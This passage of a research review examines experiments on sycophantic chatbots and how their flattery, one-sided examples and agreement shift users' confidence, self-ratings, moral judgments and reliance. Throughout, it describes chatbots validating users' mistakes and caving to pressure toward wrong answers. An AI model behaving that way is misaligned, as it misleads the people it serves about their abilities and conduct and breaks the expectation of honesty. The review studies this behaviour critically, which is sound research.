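Higher self-ratings don't show that people judged themselves less accurately. Rathje and colleagues report how intelligent people thought they were, not how they did on an intelligence test. Researchers can sometimes detect error in a group without a test, because the true percentile ranks of a representative sample should average about 50. If people in such a sample believe, on average, that they are more intelligent than 65% of the population, their average overestimate is 15 percentage points. If a chatbot raises that belief to 70%, the overestimate grows to 20 points. But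 volunteers for online studies may differ from the public. People also disagree about what makes someone empathetic, so most could be above average by their own standards.

The third experiment tested which part of sycophancy mattered, using 1,183 people and chatbots based on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated people or disagreed with them. One-sided facts caused most of the change in how certain and extreme people's views were. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

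So a chatbot can please people by validating them without making them much more certain that they are right. But this result concerns political opinions. Validation could have more effect on how people rate themselves, because facts about gun control give them little reason to think they are more empathetic than others.

A chatbot without special instructions most resembles what people use every day. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models in Rathje and colleagues' research had no effect on political attitudes. The changes came from models the researchers had instructed to be unusually agreeable or unusually challenging.

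### Examples chosen to fit a guess

If one-sided facts make people more certain, the cause may have little to do with vanity. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that even a perfect reasoner would become overconfident if a chatbot chose its examples to fit what the reasoner already believed.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a hidden rule generates sets of three numbers, and a learner who has seen 2-4-6 is considering only two possibilities: "even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two". The learner thinks these equally likely. The true rule is "even numbers", and one in ten of the sets it generates happens to go up by two. (The numbers are invented.)

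The learner tells a chatbot that the numbers go up by two, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 because it fits. A set like this is certain under the narrow rule but has only a 10% chance under the broad one, so the learner's belief in the narrow rule rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

Another example of the same kind would raise the learner's confidence to 99%. The learner's arithmetic is correct, but it rests on the wrong assumption that the chatbot picked its examples without regard to the guess. If the chatbot had picked them that way, nine times out of ten it would have offered a set such as 4-18-10, which rules out the narrow rule at once.

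Now imagine many such learners, half of whom guess the narrow rule and half the broad one. Those who guess the narrow rule end up 91% sure of it. For those who guess the broad rule, the chatbot draws examples from all the sets of even numbers. Nine tenths of them see a set that rules out the narrow rule, and the other tenth see one that makes them 91% sure of it. The average belief in the narrow rule is therefore

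½ × 0.91 + ½ × (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.91) ≈ ½

This is exactly where it started. Batista and Griffiths prove that the same is true for any set of possible rules, provided that people choose their guesses in proportion to how likely they think each rule is:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is a rule, d₀ is what the person knew before consulting the chatbot, and d₁ is the chatbot's example. Individuals become increasingly certain of whatever they guessed, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

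The argument does not depend on compliments or false statements, because 8-10-12 does fit the true rule. It could also apply to beliefs about oneself. If a student says their essay seems persuasive and a chatbot replies by quoting its two most persuasive sentences, the student sees a biased sample of their own work and could become overconfident, even without explicit praise.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people, who tried to work out a rule from sets of numbers supplied by a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, people stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The chatbot's five versions differed in how they chose the next set. If someone guessed that the numbers increased by two, one version might offer 8-10-12 and another 2-8-14. The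 table gives the results for four of the five versions.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sets | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| As it liked (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

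People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Examples that fitted a person's guess led to much higher confidence than examples that contradicted it (d = 1.04), but the difference in how many people found the rule was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). A contradicting example such as 2-8-14 may not have helped much because it suggests another narrow rule, that the numbers go up by six.

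This experiment measured accuracy as well as confidence, so it provides some evidence about calibration. The random group lost an average of 57 points of confidence, so its average must have started at 57 or higher. If people with the default chatbot began at a similar level, they ended above 60, although only 6% of them were right, which would make them overconfident by more than 50 points. Different dropout rates complicate the results. About 16% of the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess.

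The fifth chatbot comes closer to testing praise. Its instructions, based on those of Rathje and colleagues, were to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent and correct, but they did not cover how to choose examples. With this chatbot, 11.8% of people found the rule. They did no worse than people using the default chatbot, and may have done slightly better. But the enthusiastic chatbot could choose different examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate praise either. People also rated their confidence in a guess about numbers, which is very different from their view of their own intelligence.

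### Being in the right

People's judgments of their own conduct can't be checked against a list of correct answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on how chatbots affect these judgments.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged the person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the forum, then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they would be to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic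 version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table shows how ratings after sycophantic replies differed from ratings after critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the source label | +1.53 | −1.03 |
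| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, probably because people knew more about them than a chatbot could tell them. Cheng and colleagues also examined participants' messages to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of people who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so here too people may have been responding to one-sided information.

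People also rated the replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments on tone and on real conflicts, they trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more when it sided with them and were 13% more willing to use it again.

In the experiment on tone, half the replies were warm, informal and humanlike, and the other half were neutral and machinelike. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. This is some evidence that a chatbot's verdict matters more than its tone. But warmth is different from praise, and none of this research varied praise while holding the verdict constant.

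The source label did not significantly affect these two outcomes either. People trusted the reply more and rated it higher when they thought a human had written it, much as students do with feedback they believe is from an instructor. But the reply swayed them about as much when they thought it came from an AI, so telling users they are talking to a machine may do little to protect them. People who thought the adviser was more objective were affected more, whatever the label.

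All these comparisons were between approval and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. So the 1-point gap in the live chats could mean that the sycophantic chatbot made people feel more in the right, that the critical one made them feel less so, or both. A group that thought about the conflict for a few minutes without a chatbot would have helped to separate these effects.

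It is also hard to tell how accurately participants judged themselves. For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict offers a rough standard, and people who read sycophantic replies moved away from it. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right, in which case the critical chatbot misled them.

### Weaker effects on confidence

Other researchers have found that making a chatbot more sycophantic has less effect than these results suggest. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told an objective persona to put accuracy before agreement, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave a baseline persona no special instructions. The personas behaved very differently. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up giving the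 right answer 82% of the time, and the strongly sycophantic persona only 9%.

Two hundred people then discussed three questions with one of the personas. One question was whether a four-day week should become the standard. Their confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between personas (p = 0.30). They changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, again with no significant difference between personas.

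Confidence fell most often with the objective persona, in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, 7.0% for the mildly sycophantic persona and 9.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. The difference between the objective persona and the baseline was statistically significant, but the overall difference among the four personas narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested (p = 0.056).

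These results conflict less with those of Rathje and colleagues than they seem to. Only about 50 people used each persona, too few to detect a modest difference in average confidence. Naveed and Fain's objective persona disagreed with people only when it had grounds to, while Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbot was designed to challenge them. The baseline was also fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on standard tests, so adding more sycophancy may have changed little.

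Every persona talked about the topic, so we can't tell whether the general rise in confidence came from the chatbot. People may become surer of an opinion just by putting it into words. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they varied agreement and tone together. Policy questions also have no correct answers to check anyone's confidence against.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is more informative because it included a group that didn't chat and some tasks with correct answers. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included working out a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or spent about three minutes discussing the decision with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

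On average, 62% of the considerations that even the ordinary chatbot raised supported the way the user was leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Yet talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, while talking to the more sycophantic one had no significant effect. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

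On tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised their certainty by 0.14, so at least some of their extra confidence was justified. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by more and reduced errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. This is the pattern one would expect if sycophancy causes overconfidence, but it doesn't measure calibration directly, because changes in error size and certainty are not on a common scale.

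The results look very different from those of Batista and Griffiths, whose default chatbot left people confident and wrong. This may be because the chatbots in the number game supplied only examples, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks could explain a calculation or raise a consideration the person had missed. A reply that leans 62% towards the user also still contains a good deal that doesn't lean that way.

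Conlon and Schwardmann also rated how far the chatbot agreed with users, how much it flattered them and what share of its arguments supported their side. The share of supporting arguments best predicted how the chatbot influenced decisions, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Since they did not vary flattery separately, this is only a correlation. But Rathje and colleagues also found that facts affected people's certainty more than validation did, and Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone had no effect on people's judgments. All three results suggest that the content of a chatbot's replies matters more than its compliments. However, these studies concern confidence in opinions, decisions and conduct, and praise might have more influence on what people think of their abilities.

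### Feeling competent without gaining confidence

Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, came closer to measuring beliefs about ability. They asked 137 people to write a cover letter for a job in social media. A few days later, the participants received harsh criticism and revised their letters. GPT-4 had written the criticism, but the researchers did not tell participants until the end, and only about a quarter guessed.

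For some participants, GPT-4 also added a summary of about 50 words that put the criticism in a positive light. One summary called the letter "a promising foundation for showcasing your talents" and described the feedback as a splendid opportunity. Yang and colleagues also gave each participant a randomly chosen score for the letter, either 4 or 2 out of 5.

The positive summary made the feedback feel more positive, with an average rating of 4.74 out of 7 compared with 3.92 without it. People who received it also felt more competent while revising (5.02 compared with 4.39). But after the criticism, people in every group became less confident that they could write a good cover letter, and the summary did not significantly change the drop.

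These two results can both be true because the questions measured different things. The competence questions measured how capable people had felt while reading the feedback and revising, while the self-efficacy questions measured whether they thought they had the skills to write such a letter. Kind feedback can make a task feel better without changing what people believe about their skills. This fits Bandura's view that it is hard to talk people into confidence.

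People who had received the summary also judged their revised letters more favorably, giving themselves 5.62 out of 7 on a measure that combined effort, quality and confidence in the result, compared with 5.15 for the others. Two raters who did not know the purpose of the study scored the letters and found no significant difference between the groups. Based on the published averages, the summary raised people's own ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations and the raters' scores by less than 0.1.

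This result suggests the miscalibration that critics of flattering chatbots fear, but the combined measure included effort, and people may have been right that they had tried harder. With 137 participants, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement in the letters. The low score led people to change more of their text, though again without a significant gain in quality.

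Besides giving praise, the summary also repeated advice from the criticism in gentler words, encouraged the writer and gave them more to read. A neutral summary of the same length would have shown whether the positive wording caused the effect.

### Separating praise from agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues observe that research on language models rarely measures praise on its own. One reason is that chatbots told to be sycophantic usually both compliment and agree with the user, while those told to be critical tend to do neither.

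A chatbot can compliment people without validating their mistakes, as *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo et al., 2025) illustrates. In the study, novices worked on a complex problem with a chatbot that either validated their misconceptions or corrected them. Performance improved significantly only with the corrective chatbot. People relied on unhelpful answers in 47.4% of interactions with the validating chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one. Most participants (71%) did not notice the sycophancy, and they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. The paper's example of a corrective reply begins with a compliment: "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". If the corrective chatbot often wrote like this, compliments did not stop people from learning that they were wrong.

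In an experiment on driverless cars, Sun and Wang varied whether a chatbot was complimentary separately from whether it agreed with participants, but participants barely noticed the difference in manner. They rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81 on a seven-point scale for qualities such as being warm, encouraging and complimentary. The main outcome was trust, not self-assessment.

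An experiment could isolate praise by using Sun and Wang's design with a different task. Suppose people take a 20-question maths test, showing their working, and a chatbot comments on it. The comments include either a compliment or a neutral sentence of the same length, and they either correct the person's mistakes or accept them. Afterwards, people estimate how many questions they got right. The table gives invented results for the average overestimate.

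| | No praise | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot corrects mistakes | 1 question | 2 questions |
| Chatbot accepts mistakes | 4 questions | 5 questions |

In this example, praise adds 1 question to the overestimate and agreement adds 3. Researchers who compared only a flattering, agreeable chatbot with a plain, critical one would find a 4-question difference and might attribute all of it to flattery.

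The researchers would have to write the comments in advance, or at least check them, because a chatbot writing its own might mention more of a person's successes when it praised them. Every version should point to the same steps in the person's working, and the praise should add no other information. To compare deserved with undeserved praise, the researchers could assign praise at random among people with similar scores.

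Asking people to estimate how well they did both before and after the chatbot's comments would show how far their view moved and whether it became more accurate. They could also rate their confidence in each answer, to show whether praise made it harder for them to tell right answers from wrong ones. A second test a few days later, without the chatbot, would show whether they still expected to do better and whether they did.

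If praise raised people's estimates by 0.2 standard deviations, such an experiment would need about 800 people, half of them praised, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Testing whether praise has more influence when the chatbot also agrees would take several times as many. Samples of this size are feasible, since Rathje and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 people and Cheng and colleagues more than 2,400.

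## Does using AI distort self-assessment even without praise?

People who use a chatbot for a task often overestimate how well they did, even when nobody has told the chatbot to praise them. But people also overestimate themselves without a chatbot, and in the most direct comparison the error was about the same size. So overconfidence after using a chatbot isn't by itself evidence that praise caused it.

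Using a chatbot could distort self-assessment even without praise. Users may credit themselves with work the chatbot did. Because its explanations read smoothly, they may feel they have understood a method they couldn't apply alone. They may also compare themselves with the chatbot and feel more or less able as a result.

### Solving logic problems with ChatGPT

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT appeared beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before they answered. On average, they solved 12.98 problems but thought they had solved 16.50.

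An earlier sample of 3,543 people who had no help averaged 9.45 on the same problems, so ChatGPT seems to have added about 3.5 points. Participants guessed they would have solved 11.61 without it, so they credited it with about 4.9 points.

In their second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues analysed the results of 452 people who did the same problems either with ChatGPT or, in a comparison group, without it. They promised everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

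| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without ChatGPT | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and people's estimates of their own scores by 3.5, so it hardly changed how much they overestimated themselves. It also made little difference to how well they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The chance that someone was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one was 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without it.

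The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people who worked without ChatGPT but only 5 of the 250 who used it. Most of those excluded had finished too quickly. If the people who rushed also judged their own performance inaccurately, excluding them made the group without ChatGPT look more accurate than it was.

The second experiment in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* gives little support to the causal claim in the title. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, also writes that AI widens the gap between performance and self-assessment, citing the first experiment, in which performance rose by about 3 points and people overestimated themselves by about 4. Those two figures aren't enough to show that the gap widened, because people might have overestimated themselves by 4 points without AI.

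Participants may also have misjudged ChatGPT more than themselves. After the first experiment, they guessed that ChatGPT would have solved an average of 17.7 of the 20 problems on its own. (A few people must have guessed more than 20, so the typical guess was probably a little lower.) When the researchers ran ChatGPT alone 100 times, it averaged 13.65. About 59% of participants relied on it heavily, often copying in the questions and accepting its answers. Someone who did this and thought ChatGPT was nearly always right would expect a high score without thinking any better of their own logic.

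People's guesses about how they would do without AI barely changed, averaging 11.64 before the task and 11.61 after it, which supports this explanation. Using ChatGPT left them far too optimistic about their joint score, but it didn't raise their opinion of what they could do alone.

The researchers did not report how often ChatGPT complimented anyone, so praise could have contributed to the high estimates. But a chatbot has little to praise when a person pastes in a multiple-choice question.

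### Skill and overestimation

On tests like this one, weak performers usually overestimate their scores the most, while strong performers may underestimate theirs. This is the Dunning–Kruger effect, and psychologists disagree about how much of it is a statistical artefact. Fernandes and colleagues tested whether it survives the use of AI with a model of how people's skill is related to their estimates:

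chance of answering correctly = Φ(θ)

chance the person thinks they have = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is the person's skill, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The bias b raises everyone's estimate. If σ is 1, estimates follow skill closely, apart from this bias. If σ is greater than 1, estimates bunch towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong ones do.

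The researchers estimated b at 0.23 and σ at 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI, and b at 0.45 and σ at 1.01 for the first ChatGPT group. The table shows what these values imply for two people with different scores out of 20.

| Actual score | Estimate without ChatGPT | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Weak performers overestimate their performance with or without ChatGPT, while strong performers underestimate theirs without it and overestimate it with it. In the second experiment, σ was again close to 1 with ChatGPT (1.13) and higher without it (1.53), but the bias no longer differed clearly between the groups (0.63 with ChatGPT and 0.75 without).

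Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared with AI. That conclusion depends on their model of the data, because in the raw scores the weakest group still overestimated their performance more than the strongest. In the first experiment, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated by about 4.5 points on average, and the 22 highest by 1.7.

The 22 highest scorers all got 16. When people take most of their answers from the same chatbot, their scores bunch together and are a weaker measure of their own skill. The researchers acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they were doing. The result therefore doesn't mean that AI taught weak reasoners to recognise their limits.

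### Assisted answers and unaided ability

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), access to AI seemed to improve calibration. The researchers gave difficult biology tasks to 57 people with little biology experience, who had either several chatbots or only the internet. Access to chatbots raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Both groups were overconfident, but when people were 100% sure of an answer, they scored about 45% on average with chatbots and 35% without.

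People with chatbots were also more confident in general, so they could have been better calibrated at each level of confidence and still more overconfident on average. Suppose that people give 100% confidence to half their answers with a chatbot, but to only a tenth without one, and give the remaining answers 20%. (Apart from the 45% and 35%, the numbers are invented.)

| | Right when 100% sure | Right when 20% sure | Average overconfidence |
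|---|---|---|---|
| With chatbot | 45% | 10% | 32.5 points |
| Without chatbot | 35% | 5% | 20 points |

The chatbot group is closer to the truth at both levels of confidence, but it claims certainty much more often. To find out whether this happened in the biology tasks, we would need to know how often each group chose each level.

The logic and biology experiments both asked people to judge answers they had produced with help, but a student about to sit an exam needs to know what they can do alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people predict their unaided performance. In the study, 704 British adults practised fraction arithmetic with or without an AI assistant, predicted how many of six problems they would solve without help, and then took the test.

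On average, people did better than they had predicted. Those who had practised without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 problems, and those who had an assistant but no other intervention underestimated theirs by 0.53. Their average scores were 3.9 and 3.7 respectively, so they had predicted about 3.0 and 3.2. AI may have made people slightly more confident and slightly less able, but neither the scores nor the accuracy of the predictions differed reliably between the two groups.

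A likely reason people underestimated themselves on the fractions test but overestimated themselves on the logic problems is that Maier and colleagues showed participants the correct solution after every fractions practice problem, so they had seen their own mistakes. Participants also predicted their scores before the test, when they couldn't be misled by how well it seemed to have gone. Test difficulty doesn't explain the difference, because the fractions group without AI and the first ChatGPT group both got about 65% right.

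The assistant also did relatively little of the work. It gave complete answers only on request, and 61% of participants who had only the assistant never asked for one. Some other participants received messages about how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. These messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and improved test scores, but did not make people's predictions noticeably more accurate.

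Heavier use of AI may be more misleading. Koch describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, in which those using an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later test without it. According to Maier and colleagues, the students did not recognise this decline. Doing well in practice could have been enough to make them misjudge their unaided ability, even without compliments from the tutor.

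How students use a chatbot may affect how accurately they judge their own understanding. In *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026), statistics students who used a chatbot for hints and explanations seemed to judge their understanding more accurately than other students did. But the final analysis covered only 37 students, and the researchers grouped them partly by how they had chosen to use the chatbot. Careful students may be more likely both to ask for hints and to know their own limits. The researchers also treated a self-rating of 7 out of 10 as equal to a test score of 70%, although a student who answers "7" may not be predicting a score.

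### Fluent explanations

Fluent explanations could inflate confidence by making a problem feel easier than it is. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 559 people, who solved ten logic problems with an AI. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw its full reasoning and could then press a button for the answer.

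| What the AI showed | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 |
| Full reasoning, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 |

People who saw the full reasoning overestimated themselves the most because they solved fewer problems and did not notice. They didn't think they had done better than the others. The length or fluency of the reasoning may not have caused their lower scores, because the reasoning also came from a different model and the extra button may have changed how people used the answers.

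The experiment offers some indirect support for an effect of fluency. People found the chatbot more interesting and exciting when it showed its reasoning, and those who found it more appealing tended to overestimate themselves more. But the second finding is a correlation, and people may have enjoyed the chatbot more because they thought they were doing well. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the overestimation came from using a chatbot.

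Koch also describes a 2025 experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell which answers were correct. Confidence in an AI is different from confidence in oneself, but one may affect the other. In an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, which Koch also reviews, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. A chatbot that sounds sure of its answers could therefore raise a user's confidence in their own judgment without saying anything about the user.

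### Comparing oneself with AI

People often judge their own ability by comparing themselves with others, and they may also compare themselves with AI. In experiments published in 2025, Taly Reich and Jacob Teeny found that people became more confident in their own creativity after seeing creative work labelled as made by AI. This is probably because people don't think of AI as very creative, so its work seems easy to beat.

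This effect doesn't require the AI to help people or comment on their work, but it could easily be mistaken for an effect of praise. Suppose a student shows a chatbot a poem, and it replies with a compliment and a clumsy verse of its own. If the student then feels more creative, the verse may have contributed as much as the compliment.

Comparison should work differently when the AI seems better than the user. People in the first ChatGPT experiment expected ChatGPT to solve about six more logic problems on its own than they would on theirs, so comparing themselves with it gave them little reason to feel clever. But their estimates of their own unaided scores did not fall. A chatbot's praise for someone's logic may also be less convincing when it appears next to a solution they know they couldn't have produced.

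### Separating these effects from praise

Researchers could separate these explanations as follows.

| Possible cause | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot does the work | Whether it solves the problems | The amount and tone of conversation |
| Fluent explanations | Polished or awkward wording | The model, answers and facts |
| Comparison with AI | Whether an example is labelled as AI or human work | The example itself |
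| Praise | A compliment or a neutral sentence | The help, explanations and examples |

Expecting AI to help may also raise people's confidence. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people overestimated the benefits of sham AI systems. A group that believed it had AI help but received none would show how much of the increase in confidence came from that belief.

A study of chatbot praise also needs a comparison group without a chatbot. Suppose researchers repeated the second ChatGPT experiment with a third group, whose chatbot gave the same help with compliments, and that group overestimated its score by 4.5 points. The compliments would have added only about 0.7 points, because people already overestimated by 3.82 points with ordinary ChatGPT and by 3.91 without any AI. A researcher who looked only at the third group might blame flattery for the whole error.

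The researchers should ask people separately how many problems they solved with the chatbot, how many the chatbot would solve alone and how many they could solve without it. A compliment such as "You're good at logic" would probably affect mainly people's estimates of how many they could solve alone, and a mistaken belief that the chatbot is always right their estimates of how many they solved with it.

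## Do people come to prefer and depend on a chatbot that praises them?

After a short conversation, people tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side, and they say they would use it again. There is much less evidence that they come to depend on it. None of the trials that lasted several days or weeks varied praise by itself.

Wanting to return to a chatbot is different from wanting to work. One student might open a chatbot every evening to hear that an essay is going well without adding a paragraph, while another might be encouraged by a single compliment, finish the essay and never open the chatbot again. These motivations are hard to tell apart in a game such as Refraction, because players practise fractions only while they are playing. Researchers can measure them separately when a chatbot comments on work done elsewhere.

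### Liking one chatbot and writing more to another

In an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, one chatbot drew the most effort from people, but they most wanted to use a different one again. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model without special instructions.

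People found the validating chatbot more appealing and more enjoyable to talk to, and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Hall and Hart take the longer, deeper replies as a sign that people were thinking harder. But people may also write more when they are defending themselves, and those who felt they had learned more may not have.

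The unmodified chatbot scored close to the validating one on appeal, enjoyment and depth of thinking. Lee concludes that ordinary chatbots already lean towards agreement, which training on users' approval would tend to produce. But the results could look the same if the unmodified chatbot was fairly balanced and people disliked being challenged.

To separate these explanations, researchers need a chatbot that neither affirms nor challenges the user. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made one by having GPT-4o write an ordinary reply and then removing any validating language. They compared it with a sycophantic version that supported the user's views and one that challenged them. All three had the same instructions on tone, so the sycophantic version wasn't just friendlier.

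In one of their experiments, 500 Americans talked briefly to all three chatbots, which were unlabeled, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Affirmation therefore seems to attract people, although 45% preferred a chatbot that didn't take their side.

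Esteem support, Ibrahim and colleagues' term for validation and recognition of someone's strengths, is the part of this appeal closest to praise. In a separate experiment with 391 people, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher on esteem support than others rated the neutral one (d = 0.73), but not significantly higher on practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07).

These experiments measure people's intentions after a conversation, as did Cheng and colleagues' work, which found that people were more willing to reuse a chatbot that sided with them. A high rating for a kind reply is also weak evidence that someone will come back for another. *The AI Empathy Paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, describes four studies by Joshua Wenger and colleagues in which people could receive an empathetic reply from a human or from ChatGPT. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the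 time, even though people tend to rate AI replies as more empathetic and validating.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, randomly assigning them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. The topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

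The researchers measured people's mood, certainty and sense of being understood after each conversation. Every week, they asked whether people would rather take a personal problem to the chatbot or to close friends and family. At the start and end of the study, they also surveyed people's intellectual humility (accepting that one's views may be wrong), how understood they felt by other people, and how they rated themselves compared with others. The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one.

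| Outcome | Difference (d) |
|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. People using the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, but this advantage did not grow over time. Over the three weeks, mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, while people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot. Feeling understood by another person tends to go with greater humility and better relationships, but those benefits did not appear with the chatbot.

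By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. The difference from the neutral group appeared early and then persisted, so it looks more like an immediate preference than growing dependence. People did not withdraw from others, but they became slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), perhaps because talking to people seemed harder by comparison.

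The result for self-ratings differs from what Hedrih describes, where people were more inclined to think themselves better than average after a single conversation. The effect of one conversation may fade before a final survey, or the difference may come from the topic, since arguing about politics gives people more chance to feel clever than discussing their sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues' figures are compatible with an effect of up to about 0.17, so they rule out a large rise in self-regard but not a small one.

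### Chatbots that know the user

A compliment may be more convincing from a chatbot that remembers what the user was struggling with yesterday. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Tailored to you*. They analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

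Neither kind of personalisation affected people's general self-efficacy, or confidence in their abilities overall (d = −0.09 with summaries and 0.00 with the profile). As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent and useful, but this happened about equally with all three versions. Repeated use seems to improve people's opinion of a chatbot even when it remembers nothing.

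This is only indirect evidence about praise, because Akbulut and colleagues did not vary it. If all three versions complimented people equally often, comparing them would not reveal an effect of praise, however large. General self-efficacy is also very broad, so a compliment on a cover letter could make someone more confident about writing letters without changing their confidence in life as a whole.

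### Habituation, discounting and reliance

Repeated praise could affect people less as they get used to it (habituation). People could also notice that they are praised whatever they do and stop believing it (discounting). Or they could come to rely on the praise for their sense of worth and feel worse when it stops.

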